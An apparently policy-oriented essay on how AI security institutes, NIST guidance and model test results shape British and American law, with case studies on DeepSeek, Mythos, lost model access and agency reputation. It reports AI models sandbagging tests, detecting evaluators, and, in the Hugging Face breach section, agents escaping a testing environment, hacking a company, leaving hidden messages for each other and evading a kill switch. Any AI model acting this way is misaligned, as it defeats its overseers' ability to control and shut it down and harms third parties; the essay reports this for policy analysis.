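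### The objection that experts and companies write the law

Critics argue that this practice lets unelected people write the law. NIST's staff draft the text, companies comment on it, and a legislature gives it legal force, perhaps without reading it closely. With a moving reference, the same people can keep changing the law.

The commentary in Mondaq urges companies to comment on a NIST draft about the security of AI data centres, partly to ensure that it gives them "adequate flexibility", and notes that the final text may end up in federal purchasing requirements. Large companies can pay lawyers and engineers to respond to every draft, while a small campaign group may manage only one. The framework drew comments from 240 organisations, but that figure does not show whose comments NIST accepted.

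Defenders can reply that elected legislators chose to cite the text and can stop, as Colorado's did within two years. This is a good answer when a law cites a specific edition. It is weaker when the law cites whatever edition is current, because a legislature that dislikes a new edition has to notice the change and find a majority to undo it.

A second reply is that NIST published its drafts and the comments it received, so a researcher can compare them with the final text, which is rarely possible with technical assistance. But later editions may be less open than the first. The instruction to remove three subjects from the framework came from the White House, not from the comment rounds.

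Defenders also point out that a safe harbour is optional and that states usually accept several frameworks, so a company that distrusts NIST can use the ISO standard. Companies don't have that choice if the legislature imposes a duty tied to a single document, or if a government contract requires that document.

The framework does not set a level of acceptable risk, so NIST's experts have not imposed their own view of it on the public, which partly answers the objection. However, a state that turns the framework into a safe harbour may end up protecting a company that set itself a generous limit and documented it carefully. The legislature has then handed a political decision to the companies it meant to regulate, which seems a more serious problem than NIST having too much power. Legislators can reduce this problem by setting the limit themselves, as Texas partly did by banning certain uses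 outright, and leaving the agency to describe how companies should test for those uses.

### The British code of practice

The British government wrote voluntary guidance on AI security and then took it to a standards body. In January 2025, after a public call for views, DSIT published a Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI. It has 13 principles, covering everything from designing a system securely to disposing of its data and models when the system is retired. The code built on guidelines that the National Cyber Security Centre had published with CISA and other foreign agencies in 2023.

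The government intended from the start to turn the code into an international standard. It submitted the text to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), an independent body whose members include companies and governments from inside and outside the European Union. ETSI published a version as a technical specification in spring 2025, then produced a full European Standard, EN 304 223, around the start of 2026. The European Standard needed approval from national standards bodies.

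British officials had used this route before. In 2018 the government published a voluntary code for the security of internet-connected consumer products such as cameras and smart speakers. ETSI turned it into a specification in 2019 and a European Standard in 2020. Parliament then passed the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022, and regulations under it took effect in April 2024. Manufacturers may no longer sell covered products with universal default passwords, and they must tell customers how to report security flaws and how long they will receive updates. A manufacturer that meets certain provisions of the ETSI standard counts as complying with the matching legal requirements. The maximum fine is £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

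Only part of that code became binding, and that took almost six years. Ministers chose the few provisions that were easiest to check and left the rest voluntary. An official who wants the AI code to become law too could start by identifying which of its 13 principles an inspector could verify without judging the whole system.

No Act makes the AI code binding yet. Ministers could refer to the ETSI standard in regulations or guidance under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, particularly for data centres and IT providers that run AI systems, but they have not committed to doing so. If they do refer to it, they will face the same choice between citing a specific edition and citing whichever edition is current. The 2023 regulations on consumer products cite the ETSI provisions by number, which works reliably only for a known edition.

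Taking the code to ETSI also reduced the government's control over it. DSIT could have rewritten its own code at a minister's request, but the European Standard changes only through ETSI's procedures, in which British officials are one group among many. A British prime minister could not order a subject removed from the standard, as the White House is trying to do with NIST's framework. The government could still publish a different code or stop citing the standard.

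## Turning model test results into government directives

Guidance usually takes years to influence a law, but ministers can use a test result within days. On 13 April 2026, UK AISI published its test results for Mythos, a model that the American developer Anthropic had withheld from general release because it was so good at finding security flaws. Two days later, two British ministers cited the tests in an open letter to business leaders.

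A president or minister can therefore act on a result before the tested model is out of date. But an agency can only test models it has access to. For the most advanced models, access depends on a few American companies and, since 2026, on the White House.

### From access to a decision

Suppose that a developer is about to release a model that might help criminals break into hospital networks. A test has to go through five steps before it can affect a directive:

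1. Access: the developer lets the agency use the model. Testers may also ask for a version without safeguards, to separate what the model can do from what it refuses to do.
2. Evaluation: the testers give the model tools and tasks, and run each task several times. UK AISI uses its own open source software, Inspect, for this. Evaluators in the United States and elsewhere use it too, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*.
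3. Finding: the testers turn thousands of pages of logs into a few sentences that an official without technical training can understand.
4. Briefing: someone the decision-maker trusts explains the finding and the options.
5. Decision: the minister or president weighs the finding against cost, diplomacy and politics, and may do nothing.

Briefing the government on test results has sometimes been easy in Britain, because Jade Leung, UK AISI's chief technology officer, was also Prime Minister Keir Starmer's AI adviser. She could oversee a test and explain it in Downing Street. Legislators also learn of the institute's findings indirectly, for example through a House of Lords Library briefing. CAISI's findings take a longer route, normally passing through NIST and the Department of Commerce before they reach the White House.

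### What the tests measure

To measure cyber risk, testers often use capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into software and retrieve a hidden string of text. A harder test is a cyber range, a simulated network in which the model must carry out a whole attack, for example by getting into one computer, stealing passwords and reaching a protected database.

Testers check safeguards by trying to make a model answer requests it should refuse. UK AISI's trends report of December 2025 compared two models released six months apart. An expert needed about ten minutes to find a general way round the first model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for the second. But the institute found weaknesses in every system it tested.

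| Test | Typical result | What an official still needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag challenge | Share of challenges solved | Whether the model can combine several steps into an attack |
| Cyber range | Steps completed, or attempts that reach the end | Whether the attack would work on a defended network |
| Task length | The longest tasks the model can usually finish alone | Whether the tasks resemble real attacks |
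| Safeguard test | Share of harmful requests answered, or hours needed to get round the safeguards | Whether the answers would help someone to cause harm |
| Autonomy test | Whether the model can, for example, copy itself in a controlled environment | Whether it would try to do so elsewhere, and succeed |

The same report covered tests of autonomy. *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, a summary by the technology trade association techUK, reports that models increasingly had some of the abilities needed to copy themselves across the internet but were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. Some models could also "sandbag", or deliberately do badly on a test, when testers told them to. In its press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the UK government stressed that the signs of autonomy had appeared only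 in controlled experiments.

Test scores can be too high or too low. A model may do worse in the real world than in a simplified test, or better if criminals give it better tools than the testers did. It may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. The AI Security Institute has described an AI agent that identified the institute by name, despite countermeasures, and pieced together a timeline of some of its research.

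Officials lose more of this detail when they shorten a finding. UK AISI estimates how quickly the length of cyber tasks that models can finish alone is growing. According to ITPro, the institute found that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months. In their April letter, the ministers told businesses that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every four months, the journalist Quinn reported.

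Doubling every four months means eightfold growth in a year, compared with a little over fivefold for doubling every five months. The ministers may have had a newer estimate, or may have rounded down. They also applied the figure to AI's cyber abilities in general, although the AI Security Institute had measured the length of tasks in what it called its "narrow cyber suite". A model that can finish tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as dangerous to a hospital, which might have fixed the flaws that the model can exploit.

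### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told CAISI to evaluate advanced Chinese models. On 30 September, NIST published CAISI's evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI didn't need DeepSeek's cooperation, because anyone can download its models.

CAISI compared the models, R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, some of them public and some private, and ran the DeepSeek models on its own servers. NIST reported these main results:

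- The best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model.
- GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model at a similar level of performance.
- Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than those built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from the user's task.
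- The same DeepSeek model responded to 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common method of getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

A ratio like "12 times more likely" is hard to use without the underlying rates, which could be 12% and 1%, or 60% and 5%. A department deciding whether to ban a product should ask for those rates. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the report demonstrated why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted", but CAISI had tested models from only one foreign company.

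The evaluation probably had little influence on the DeepSeek bans, mainly because most of them came before it. By the spring of 2025, the US Navy, NASA and several states had barred their staff from using DeepSeek. Members of the House had introduced a bill in February to ban it from federal devices, and in June members of both chambers introduced a wider bill against AI from adversary countries.

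The annual defence act that became law in December 2025 is a better candidate for CAISI's influence, since Congress finished it after CAISI's evaluation came out. The act requires the Defense Department to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems. But Congress defined the ban by developer, so a DeepSeek model that passed all of CAISI's tests would still be banned. There is no sign of CAISI's figures or definitions in the ban.

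CAISI had access to decision-makers, because its department promoted the report. But those decision-makers already had other reasons to act. Many of the early bans came from a fear that DeepSeek's app would send users' data to China. CAISI's evaluation had little bearing on this fear, because the testers ran the models on American servers. Some legislators also wanted to keep Chinese technology out of government regardless of its quality.

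The evaluation may have helped supporters defend the bans, and companies choosing a model may have considered it. The clearest influence was the White House's influence on CAISI, since the President's plan determined whose models the centre examined.

### Mythos and the order of 2 June 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The company's own tests had found thousands of vulnerabilities in operating systems and web browsers. According to Westword's *White House Wants to Vet Powerful AI Models for Risks*, Anthropic gave the model to only about 50 companies and organisations, so they could find and fix flaws in important software. UK AISI also got access.

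The AI Security Institute reported "continued improvement" on capture-the-flag challenges and "significant improvement" on multi-step simulated attacks. Mythos solved 73% of the expert-level challenges. It was also the first model to finish a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model completed 16.

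The institute warned that the simulated network had no active defenders, so the result did not show that Mythos could break into a well-defended one. With only ten attempts, three successes are also consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

In a good briefing, an official might write that Mythos was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network, that it succeeded in three of ten attempts, and that nobody was defending the network. The official could then explain which decision the result should affect. In this case, the result supported telling companies to fix known flaws quickly, but it could not show how many companies Mythos could attack.

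In their open letter, *AI cyber threats*, the ministers Kendall and Jarvis (2026) wrote that AI models were becoming capable of work that had required "rare expertise". Wiggin's *Government publishes open letter to businesses* reports that they cited the institute's finding that Mythos was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than earlier models. This wording combined two results, an expected improvement on short challenges and a larger one on long attacks.

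UK AISI clearly influenced the text of the letter. The dates fit, the ministers credited the institute by name, and the institute was part of Kendall's department. Its influence on the decision to send a letter is less clear, because Anthropic's announcement had already received a lot of publicity. Without UK AISI, ministers might have written anyway, but they would have had to rely more on Anthropic's account of its own product. The letter was not binding, so it was not a directive.

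Mythos led to a directive in the United States. According to Westword, the New York Times reported in May that the Trump administration was considering reviewing powerful models before approving their release. On 2 June the President signed a weaker executive order. Developers can choose to give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days, and the order excludes a licensing system.

CAISI tested Mythos before the order, so the tests could have influenced it. The order's voluntary approach also resembles the pre-release testing agreements CAISI signed with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The White House may have borrowed the idea from CAISI. It may also have chosen the option companies would object to least, which would fit its general opposition to regulation.

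The testers seem unlikely to have proposed the limits in the order. Testers would normally want a guaranteed minimum period, because it takes time to learn how to get the best performance from a new model. The order says "up to 30 days", so a developer could comply by offering three. If the press reports from May were accurate, the plan became weaker as it went through the White House, which suggests that people who worried about burdening companies prevailed.

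The order could have had other causes. Anthropic's own findings were alarming enough to get the President's attention without a government test. Westword reports that the White House had also objected when Anthropic wanted to give Mythos to more organisations, so officials were already treating the model as a security problem. CAISI's findings on Mythos are not public, and outsiders would need to see its briefing to the White House and earlier drafts of the order to tell whether its work changed anything. This problem will be more common now that CAISI has stopped publishing its test reports.

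### How UK AISI lost access and regained it

UK AISI has always relied on developers' goodwill because it has no legal power to demand access to their models. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute to a 2023 Downing Street meeting between Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled that the pace of development had surprised even them.

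On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to UK AISI. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that it was the first Anthropic model the institute had been unable to test before release. Anthropic said publicly that the model was available only to a set of American organisations. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that the company gave the institute no explanation.

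Politico reported on 24 September that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes a senior official as saying this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". Yet UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that month. Either the US government had already finished reviewing Astra, or the policy did not cover every new frontier model.

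This was a request, and no known law required the companies to agree. But they had good reason to do so. Earlier in 2026, the US government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to Business Standard, so the companies might have expected the government to issue an order if they refused.

British officials played down the problem. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* reports that when MPs asked about Mythos 5.1, the government replied that UK AISI had just tested GPT-6 Astra. Henry de Zoete, one of the institute's directors, similarly argued in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the institute's relationships allowed it to test models that "represent industry-wide capability jumps".

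De Zoete's argument is reasonable for tracking the general trend, because the leading companies' models tend to improve at around the same time. It is weaker for decisions about a particular model. A minister could not learn from tests of Astra whether Mythos 5.1 had a new ability that hospitals needed to prepare for.

In October, the White House reversed its policy and UK AISI regained access to AI models for testing. Reuters (2026), in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*, relayed an 11 October Telegraph report that credited lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister. *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, from NDTV Profit, reports that Narayan credited a summit with King Charles III, where ministers were able to talk to technology executives. Neither explanation mentions the quality of the institute's tests, which suggests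 that it regained access through high-level contacts its scientists lacked.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that UK AISI got its access back after 17 days, but that is only the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. Anthropic had been withholding Mythos 5.1 since 1 September, so the institute went without it for nearly six weeks, or longer if Anthropic did not hand it over immediately.

Britain could lose access again in the same way. Asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that anyone reliant on another country's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Parliament could pass a law requiring companies to submit models, but Washington could still tell them not to. UK AISI can still test models after their release, and it can test downloadable models at any time, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's. Results that arrive after release can help companies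 defend themselves, but they come too late to affect a decision on whether the release should go ahead.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that UK AISI should rely less on early access. They suggest, for example, that it help set requirements for British firms that evaluate AI models, so that government departments know which firms to hire. The White House could not interrupt this way of influencing policy, but ministers would first have to widen the institute's remit.

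### The Hugging Face breach

Accidents sometimes alert governments to a danger before tests do. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and some unreleased models had escaped from a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* reports evidence that several agents had worked together and left messages for each other on defunct web pages and old wikis. It also describes an OpenAI agent that did not respond to a "kill switch" and got past several other safeguards before someone stopped it manually.

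Seven months earlier, UK AISI had seen signs of autonomy only in controlled experiments. The breach was much harder for ministers to dismiss because it had a victim. In a letter published by UK Parliament, the chair of a parliamentary committee asked the government whether reporting requirements for such incidents were adequate and whether developers' voluntary commitments were still sufficient.

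The breach is the most likely reason ministers accepted a clause on AI incidents in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that October. It probably also affected the timing of the incident practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published that month.

An agency can still have influence after an accident like this, because ministers need someone to explain whether it was a freak event or an early example of a pattern. Earlier test results help answer that. UK AISI's findings on self-copying and sandbagging had little visible effect on the law when it published them, but they helped officials understand the breach. If the institute had started its research in July, it would have had very little to offer by October.

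The breach also matters to CAISI and UK AISI because they run similar tests, in which they give models tools and ask them to attack simulated networks. If one of those models escaped, the agency would be responsible for an incident of its own, and developers would have a good reason to stop sharing their models. An agency that wants to keep its access to models has to show that its testing environment is secure.

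### The letter to the Prime Minister

On Monday 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that AI was at a "tipping point" and announced a set of pledges. That afternoon the government published de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), which the two directors of UK AISI had dated the day before. The timing made it look as though the letter had caused the pledges.

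The directors' main warning was that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though they remained "highly uncertain" about this. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* also quotes them as writing that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human involvement, had "come a lot closer in recent months". It reports that they saw significant limitations in current safety techniques and "no reliable evidence" that these techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

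UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, which draws on Politico, reports a warning that signs of recursive self-improvement might appear only after it had begun. HeadTopics' *KI-Watchdog warnt vor selbstentwickelnden Nachfolgern*, which summarizes a German news story, reports that the directors said no known method could fully ensure that models always act as their developers intend.

These are warnings about risk. None of the passages that Burnham and the press quoted asks for a cabinet committee or an international agreement. Those came from the Prime Minister, whose office listed the pledges in a press release. 10 Downing Street described four guardrails that Burnham wants other countries to agree to:

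- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI is a force for good, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Burnham wants the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, to adopt these in a "Manchester Compact" when Britain chairs it in 2027. He also announced the new cabinet committee on AI and offered the institute's help to other countries and developers. Before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, UK AISI is to publish details of new international standards for discussion.

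The letter came too late to be the source of the international plan. In September, Burnham had already told the United Nations that he wanted "a single set of global principles and standards" for advanced AI, and that this would be the main focus of Britain's G20 presidency, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. The Prime Minister called the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on Saturday 28 November, a day before the date on the letter. UK AISI may have influenced both steps through earlier conversations, which Downing Street confirms took place in the days before the hearing.

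The wording suggests that the letter had more influence. Burnham read the directors' main warning to MPs and repeated their statement about recursive self-improvement almost word for word. The Prime Minister also kept their caveat that they were "highly uncertain". Downing Street's press release, which reached many more people, left those words out.

UK AISI had as much access as an agency can expect. Its directors wrote directly to the Prime Minister, and he asked the institute to publish the letter. But because he made that request and the letter was dated the day before a hearing, it may have been meant partly to support a position he had already taken. An undisclosed letter that changed his mind would be stronger evidence of influence.

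The most obvious alternative cause is the cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and pensions. The attack forced the department to take some services offline in the week before the hearing, and Burnham told MPs that the attackers had used AI tools. The Prime Minister also said that there had been more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

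The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes UnHerd's Tom Ough, who thought it had taken both the DWP attack and the letter to get Burnham "truly exercised" about AI, and Politico's Andrew McDonald, who wrote that Downing Street felt it needed to show it had a grip on the issue. Developers were also issuing warnings. On the day of the hearing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a six-week delay to the next stage of developing its latest model to strengthen its safety, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*.

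Burnham ordered an urgent investigation into the DWP attack, asked the department for an expert-led review, and told the Cabinet Secretary to commission a review of every department's cyber defences. Officials have to carry out these instructions, which clearly follow from the attack. The guardrails match the letter's concerns more closely, but they are a non-binding aim for negotiations, and Burnham could only ask the companies to cooperate.

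Creating the cabinet committee was a real decision because it changes how the government works, but it is the hardest to attribute. The letter, the attack, the July breach and the political pressure would each have been a reason to create it. Downing Street papers mentioning the committee before 29 November would weaken the case that the letter prompted it, but not the case that UK AISI did, since the agency's earlier advice could have prompted the idea.

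On the public evidence, the letter most likely affected how Burnham explained the danger. Recursive self-improvement is an unusual subject for a Prime Minister to raise with MPs, and it would have been a strange way to introduce a response to a cyberattack on the benefits system. The cyberattack more likely explains the urgency. The Hugging Face breach may have mattered less by November, but it had already made talk of AI systems escaping control normal among ministers.

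The warning also relies on evidence that UK AISI can't produce by testing a finished model. Its cyber tests can show that task lengths are growing, but the institute has to depend on developers to tell it how much of the next model their AI is building. The third guardrail, under which independent experts would check how companies manage risk, also depends on information from developers. If the White House again asked the companies to stop cooperating, UK AISI would have much less to check.

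## Building and protecting a reputation for expertise

When Andy Burnham read UK AISI's warning to MPs, few of them could check whether AI systems were close to building better versions of themselves, so most had to decide whether to trust the people who wrote the warning. Neither UK AISI nor CAISI can order a company to do anything, so both depend heavily on their reputation, meaning what their audiences believe about their competence, integrity and fairness.

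### Carpenter's theory

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues that agencies gain power by earning a good reputation with the groups whose support they need. He traced how Gifford Pinchot won control of the national forests, and later wrote a book about the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines in the United States. *Reputation and Public Administration* (Carpenter and Krause, 2011) defines reputation as a set of beliefs about an organisation's "capacities, intentions, history, and mission" held across a network of audiences.

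Carpenter divides reputation into four parts and attaches questions to each, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Drug Kingpin*, a review of the book:

- Performance: does the agency get its decisions right?
- Technical skill: does it have the knowledge and methods to get them right?
- Legal procedure: does it follow the steps that law and science call for?
- Morality: does it show compassion to the people its decisions affect, and has anyone captured it or influenced it improperly?

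An agency can be technically skilled without being independent. CAISI, for example, could run an excellent test of a model and still lose trust if the model's developer had chosen the testers.

Audiences also care about different things, so a decision by CAISI that reassures the White House may worry researchers who can judge the agency's methods. CAISI's other audiences include congressional committees, AI developers and security agencies such as the NSA. The FDA similarly had to satisfy the public, Congress, drug companies, doctors and scientists.

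Politicians leave more decisions to a trusted agency because they have less reason to check its work and risk looking reckless if they overrule it. Companies, courts and foreign governments may also start to use its definitions, even where it has no power over them. But politicians who are afraid to question an agency can't hold it to account.

### The FDA and thalidomide

In a 2010 interview with the Harvard Gazette (*Peering into gearworks of FDA*), Carpenter said "the most vivid event" in building the FDA's reputation was its refusal to allow the sedative thalidomide.

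In September 1960 the drug company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide in the United States. Pregnant women elsewhere were already taking it for morning sickness. Companies had needed the FDA's approval to sell a new drug since 1938. Frances Kelsey, the medical officer who handled the application, refused to approve it without better evidence of safety. Thalidomide turned out to cause severe birth defects. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) reports more than 2,500 cases in Germany and 17 in the United States.

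Meanwhile, the FDA wanted more power, but a reform bill it had helped draft was stalling in Congress. According to a former FDA official who reviewed Carpenter's book for the magazine Asterisk, Kelsey's story rescued the bill. A subcommittee chaired by Senator Estes Kefauver, who was leading the push for reform, leaked the story to the Washington Post. The newspaper confirmed the details with the FDA and called Kelsey a heroine in a July 1962 article. President Kennedy gave her a medal in August. In October Congress passed the bill, which let the FDA regulate clinical research and require proof that a drug worked.

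The new requirement to prove that a drug works had little to do with thalidomide, which Kelsey had blocked on safety grounds under the old law. This supports Carpenter's view that the FDA and its allies shaped the outcome, since they had already drafted the text and used Kelsey's success to get it passed. But the disaster in Europe might have pushed Congress to act anyway, and the people who timed the leak worked for a senator, which shows that an agency's allies help build its reputation.

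In a draft introduction to *Reputation and Power*, Carpenter (2007) wrote, "Power supports the agency's reputation, and reputation feeds the power." He distinguishes three kinds of power that the FDA gained or strengthened. Directive power lets it tell a company to recall a drug, gatekeeping power lets it keep a drug off the market, and conceptual power lets it set the terms in which other people think about drugs. After 1962 the FDA fixed the phases of clinical trials, defined "safety" and "efficacy", and brought randomised trials into widespread use. Drug companies put their regulatory affairs departments at the centre of their organisations, and other countries copied the system.

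Kelsey had the chance to become a heroine because she could keep a drug off the market. CAISI and UK AISI have no such power over AI models, so a developer can release a model even after CAISI warns that it is dangerous. If the developer instead quietly fixes the model, the public may never learn that CAISI prevented any harm. Kelsey's success was also easy to see because other countries had allowed the drug and people there were harmed. If a tester stops a dangerous model everywhere, there is no such comparison.

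The AI institutes have a better chance of gaining conceptual power. If developers and legislators adopt CAISI's method of measuring uplift, for example, CAISI will have helped decide which models count as dangerous. Some evaluators already build their tests with UK AISI's Inspect software.

However, an agency's reputation can suffer even when it performs well. The FDA authorised COVID-19 vaccines in record time, and its reputation then fell sharply as opinion on the vaccines split along party lines.

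### Whom to hire

An AI testing agency needs people who know how companies build advanced models. Most of them work for those companies or for research groups with strong views on AI risk. They bring skills that the government lacks, but those from companies may have friends, shares or future jobs at the companies they test, and those from research groups may look like campaigners. Career civil servants know the rules on spending and on contact with Congress, and are harder to accuse of serving a company or a cause. But an official who has never tested a model may not notice when a developer's account of its own tests is misleading.

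CAISI ran into this problem within months of its creation. According to VentureBeat, members of the House science committee from both parties wrote to NIST in December 2023 to criticise its lack of transparency about planned research grants for the new institute. NIST had not announced a competition for the grants. One possible recipient was RAND, a think tank with ties to the AI industry and to effective altruism, a movement that aims to do as much good as possible and includes many people who worry about an AI catastrophe. RAND might have been the best choice, but without a competition NIST could not show that it was.

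In March 2024 VentureBeat reported that NIST staff had threatened to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano, who had led research at OpenAI on making models behave as people intend. They feared that Christiano's ties to effective altruism would compromise the institute's objectivity, and one source complained that managers had rushed the appointment through. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists called Christiano "extremely qualified" to work on risks such as biological weapons, but found the scientists' worries understandable because NIST was used to careful measurement and was now trying to evaluate hypothetical risks.

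The report of threatened resignations relied on at least two anonymous sources. After the Department of Commerce confirmed the appointment in April, Ars Technica found no public announcement from any NIST employee who was considering leaving. Christiano kept the job after the administration that appointed him left office, and according to Transformer he was still CAISI's head of AI safety in July 2026. The dispute may have lost CAISI some goodwill inside NIST, but there is no public evidence that any scientists left NIST because of it.

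Two years later, a background in industry caused a much bigger problem. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. The Pentagon had effectively blacklisted Anthropic in February because the company refused to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. Transformer describes Burns as highly respected and attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic.

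Burns's successor, Chris Fall, had a much more conventional government career and the right connections, but his appointment did not bring stability either. He had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science during President Trump's first term, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. He resigned in July after about three months, and the administration gave no reason. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, and CAISI still had no permanent director in November.

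Frequent changes of leadership can weaken an agency even if its testers stay. An acting head with another full-time job has less time to defend the agency, and other departments don't know whether the agency's promises will still hold in three months. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, pointed out that Fall left at a delicate moment for federal technology policy.

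New agencies also find it hard to protect their staff. In February 2025, when the Trump administration was threatening job cuts, Fortune (2025) reported that most of CAISI's staff were still on probation. Probationary employees are easier to dismiss than established ones, so an agency that hires quickly to meet a deadline can lose those people soon after an election.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House hearing in July 2026 that experts in testing could easily earn more in the private sector. According to FedScoop, he wanted CAISI to recruit them for temporary "tours of duty". This would bring in people who know the latest methods, but many would expect to return to the industry soon, and the agency would have to keep replacing them. Barring staff from testing their former employer's models, and publishing that rule, would partly address the conflicts of interest.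 A small centre may struggle to follow the rule if most of its best testers come from the same few companies.

UK AISI has been more successful at recruiting than CAISI, and Transformer estimates that it has more than three times as many staff. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, it has brought leading technical experts into government despite paying less than the private sector. These experts work with people who know how government works. In September 2025 it appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ as interim director. The appointment probably helped with the security services, though it could make researchers who value openness more cautious.

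### New names and new departments

A government that distrusts an agency may keep it under a different name. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", according to CIO Dive. The institute's standards had been voluntary, so the statement was mostly a signal to companies and the President's supporters.

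Carvao (2025) saw the new name as a sign of changed priorities, from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competition. But the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the "continuation of the Institute's core mission" in a statement published in MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The group may have stressed continuity because it wanted the new administration to keep the centre.

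Events over the next year support both views. Transformer's sources said that CAISI continued its testing and research as before, and it kept senior staff such as Christiano. But the emphasis of its mission changed, with NIST (2025) describing the centre as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and research on commercial AI systems. This wording may have helped CAISI survive under a president who had revoked the order that led to its creation. It also gave sceptics a reason to ask whether the centre worked for the public or for the companies.

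The British government had renamed its own institute four months earlier, changing "Safety" to "Security". Ministers announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and would set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office. This narrowed the institute's public role and brought its work closer to the concerns of the security services. The institute continued to research AI systems escaping human control, which was a major part of its trends report that December.

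Burnham's reorganisation in July 2026 moved UK AISI to the Cabinet Office. Dunlop criticised the decision in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, published by the Institute for Government, a think tank. Reorganisations take time and money, and this one left the AI minister working across two departments. Dunlop also doubted that centralising AI would help the public sector adopt it, because the Government Digital Service had struggled to modernise government from the Cabinet Office.

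Dunlop's article does not mention UK AISI, and some of its argument applies less well there. The Government Digital Service had to persuade every department to change its computer systems. UK AISI mainly needs to test models and be heard by senior ministers, and the Cabinet Office may be a good place to do that, even though the move separated the institute from the team working on the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill.

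### Publishing findings or briefing privately

An agency that publishes its findings lets researchers check its methods and gives legislators something to quote. Events can also later confirm a report's predictions, which helps an agency without the power to approve or block AI systems show that its judgment is sound. Private briefings have advantages too. A detailed public report might help criminals exploit a flaw before companies fix it. Developers may share more with testers who won't publish embarrassing results, and officials can be more candid about weak evidence in private.

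In late 2024, CAISI released joint tests with UK AISI of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Its more recent reports included the DeepSeek evaluation and assessments of other Chinese models, such as Z.ai's GLM-5.2. NDTV notes that CAISI has revealed little about how it evaluates models. If an agency publishes mainly on foreign competitors, readers may reasonably suspect that politics determines which results it publishes, even if each result is accurate.

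In June 2026, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the administration carried out the President's order on voluntary testing. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said some officials saw the halt as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more control over evaluations. In May, White House officials had also told CAISI to take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and xAI.

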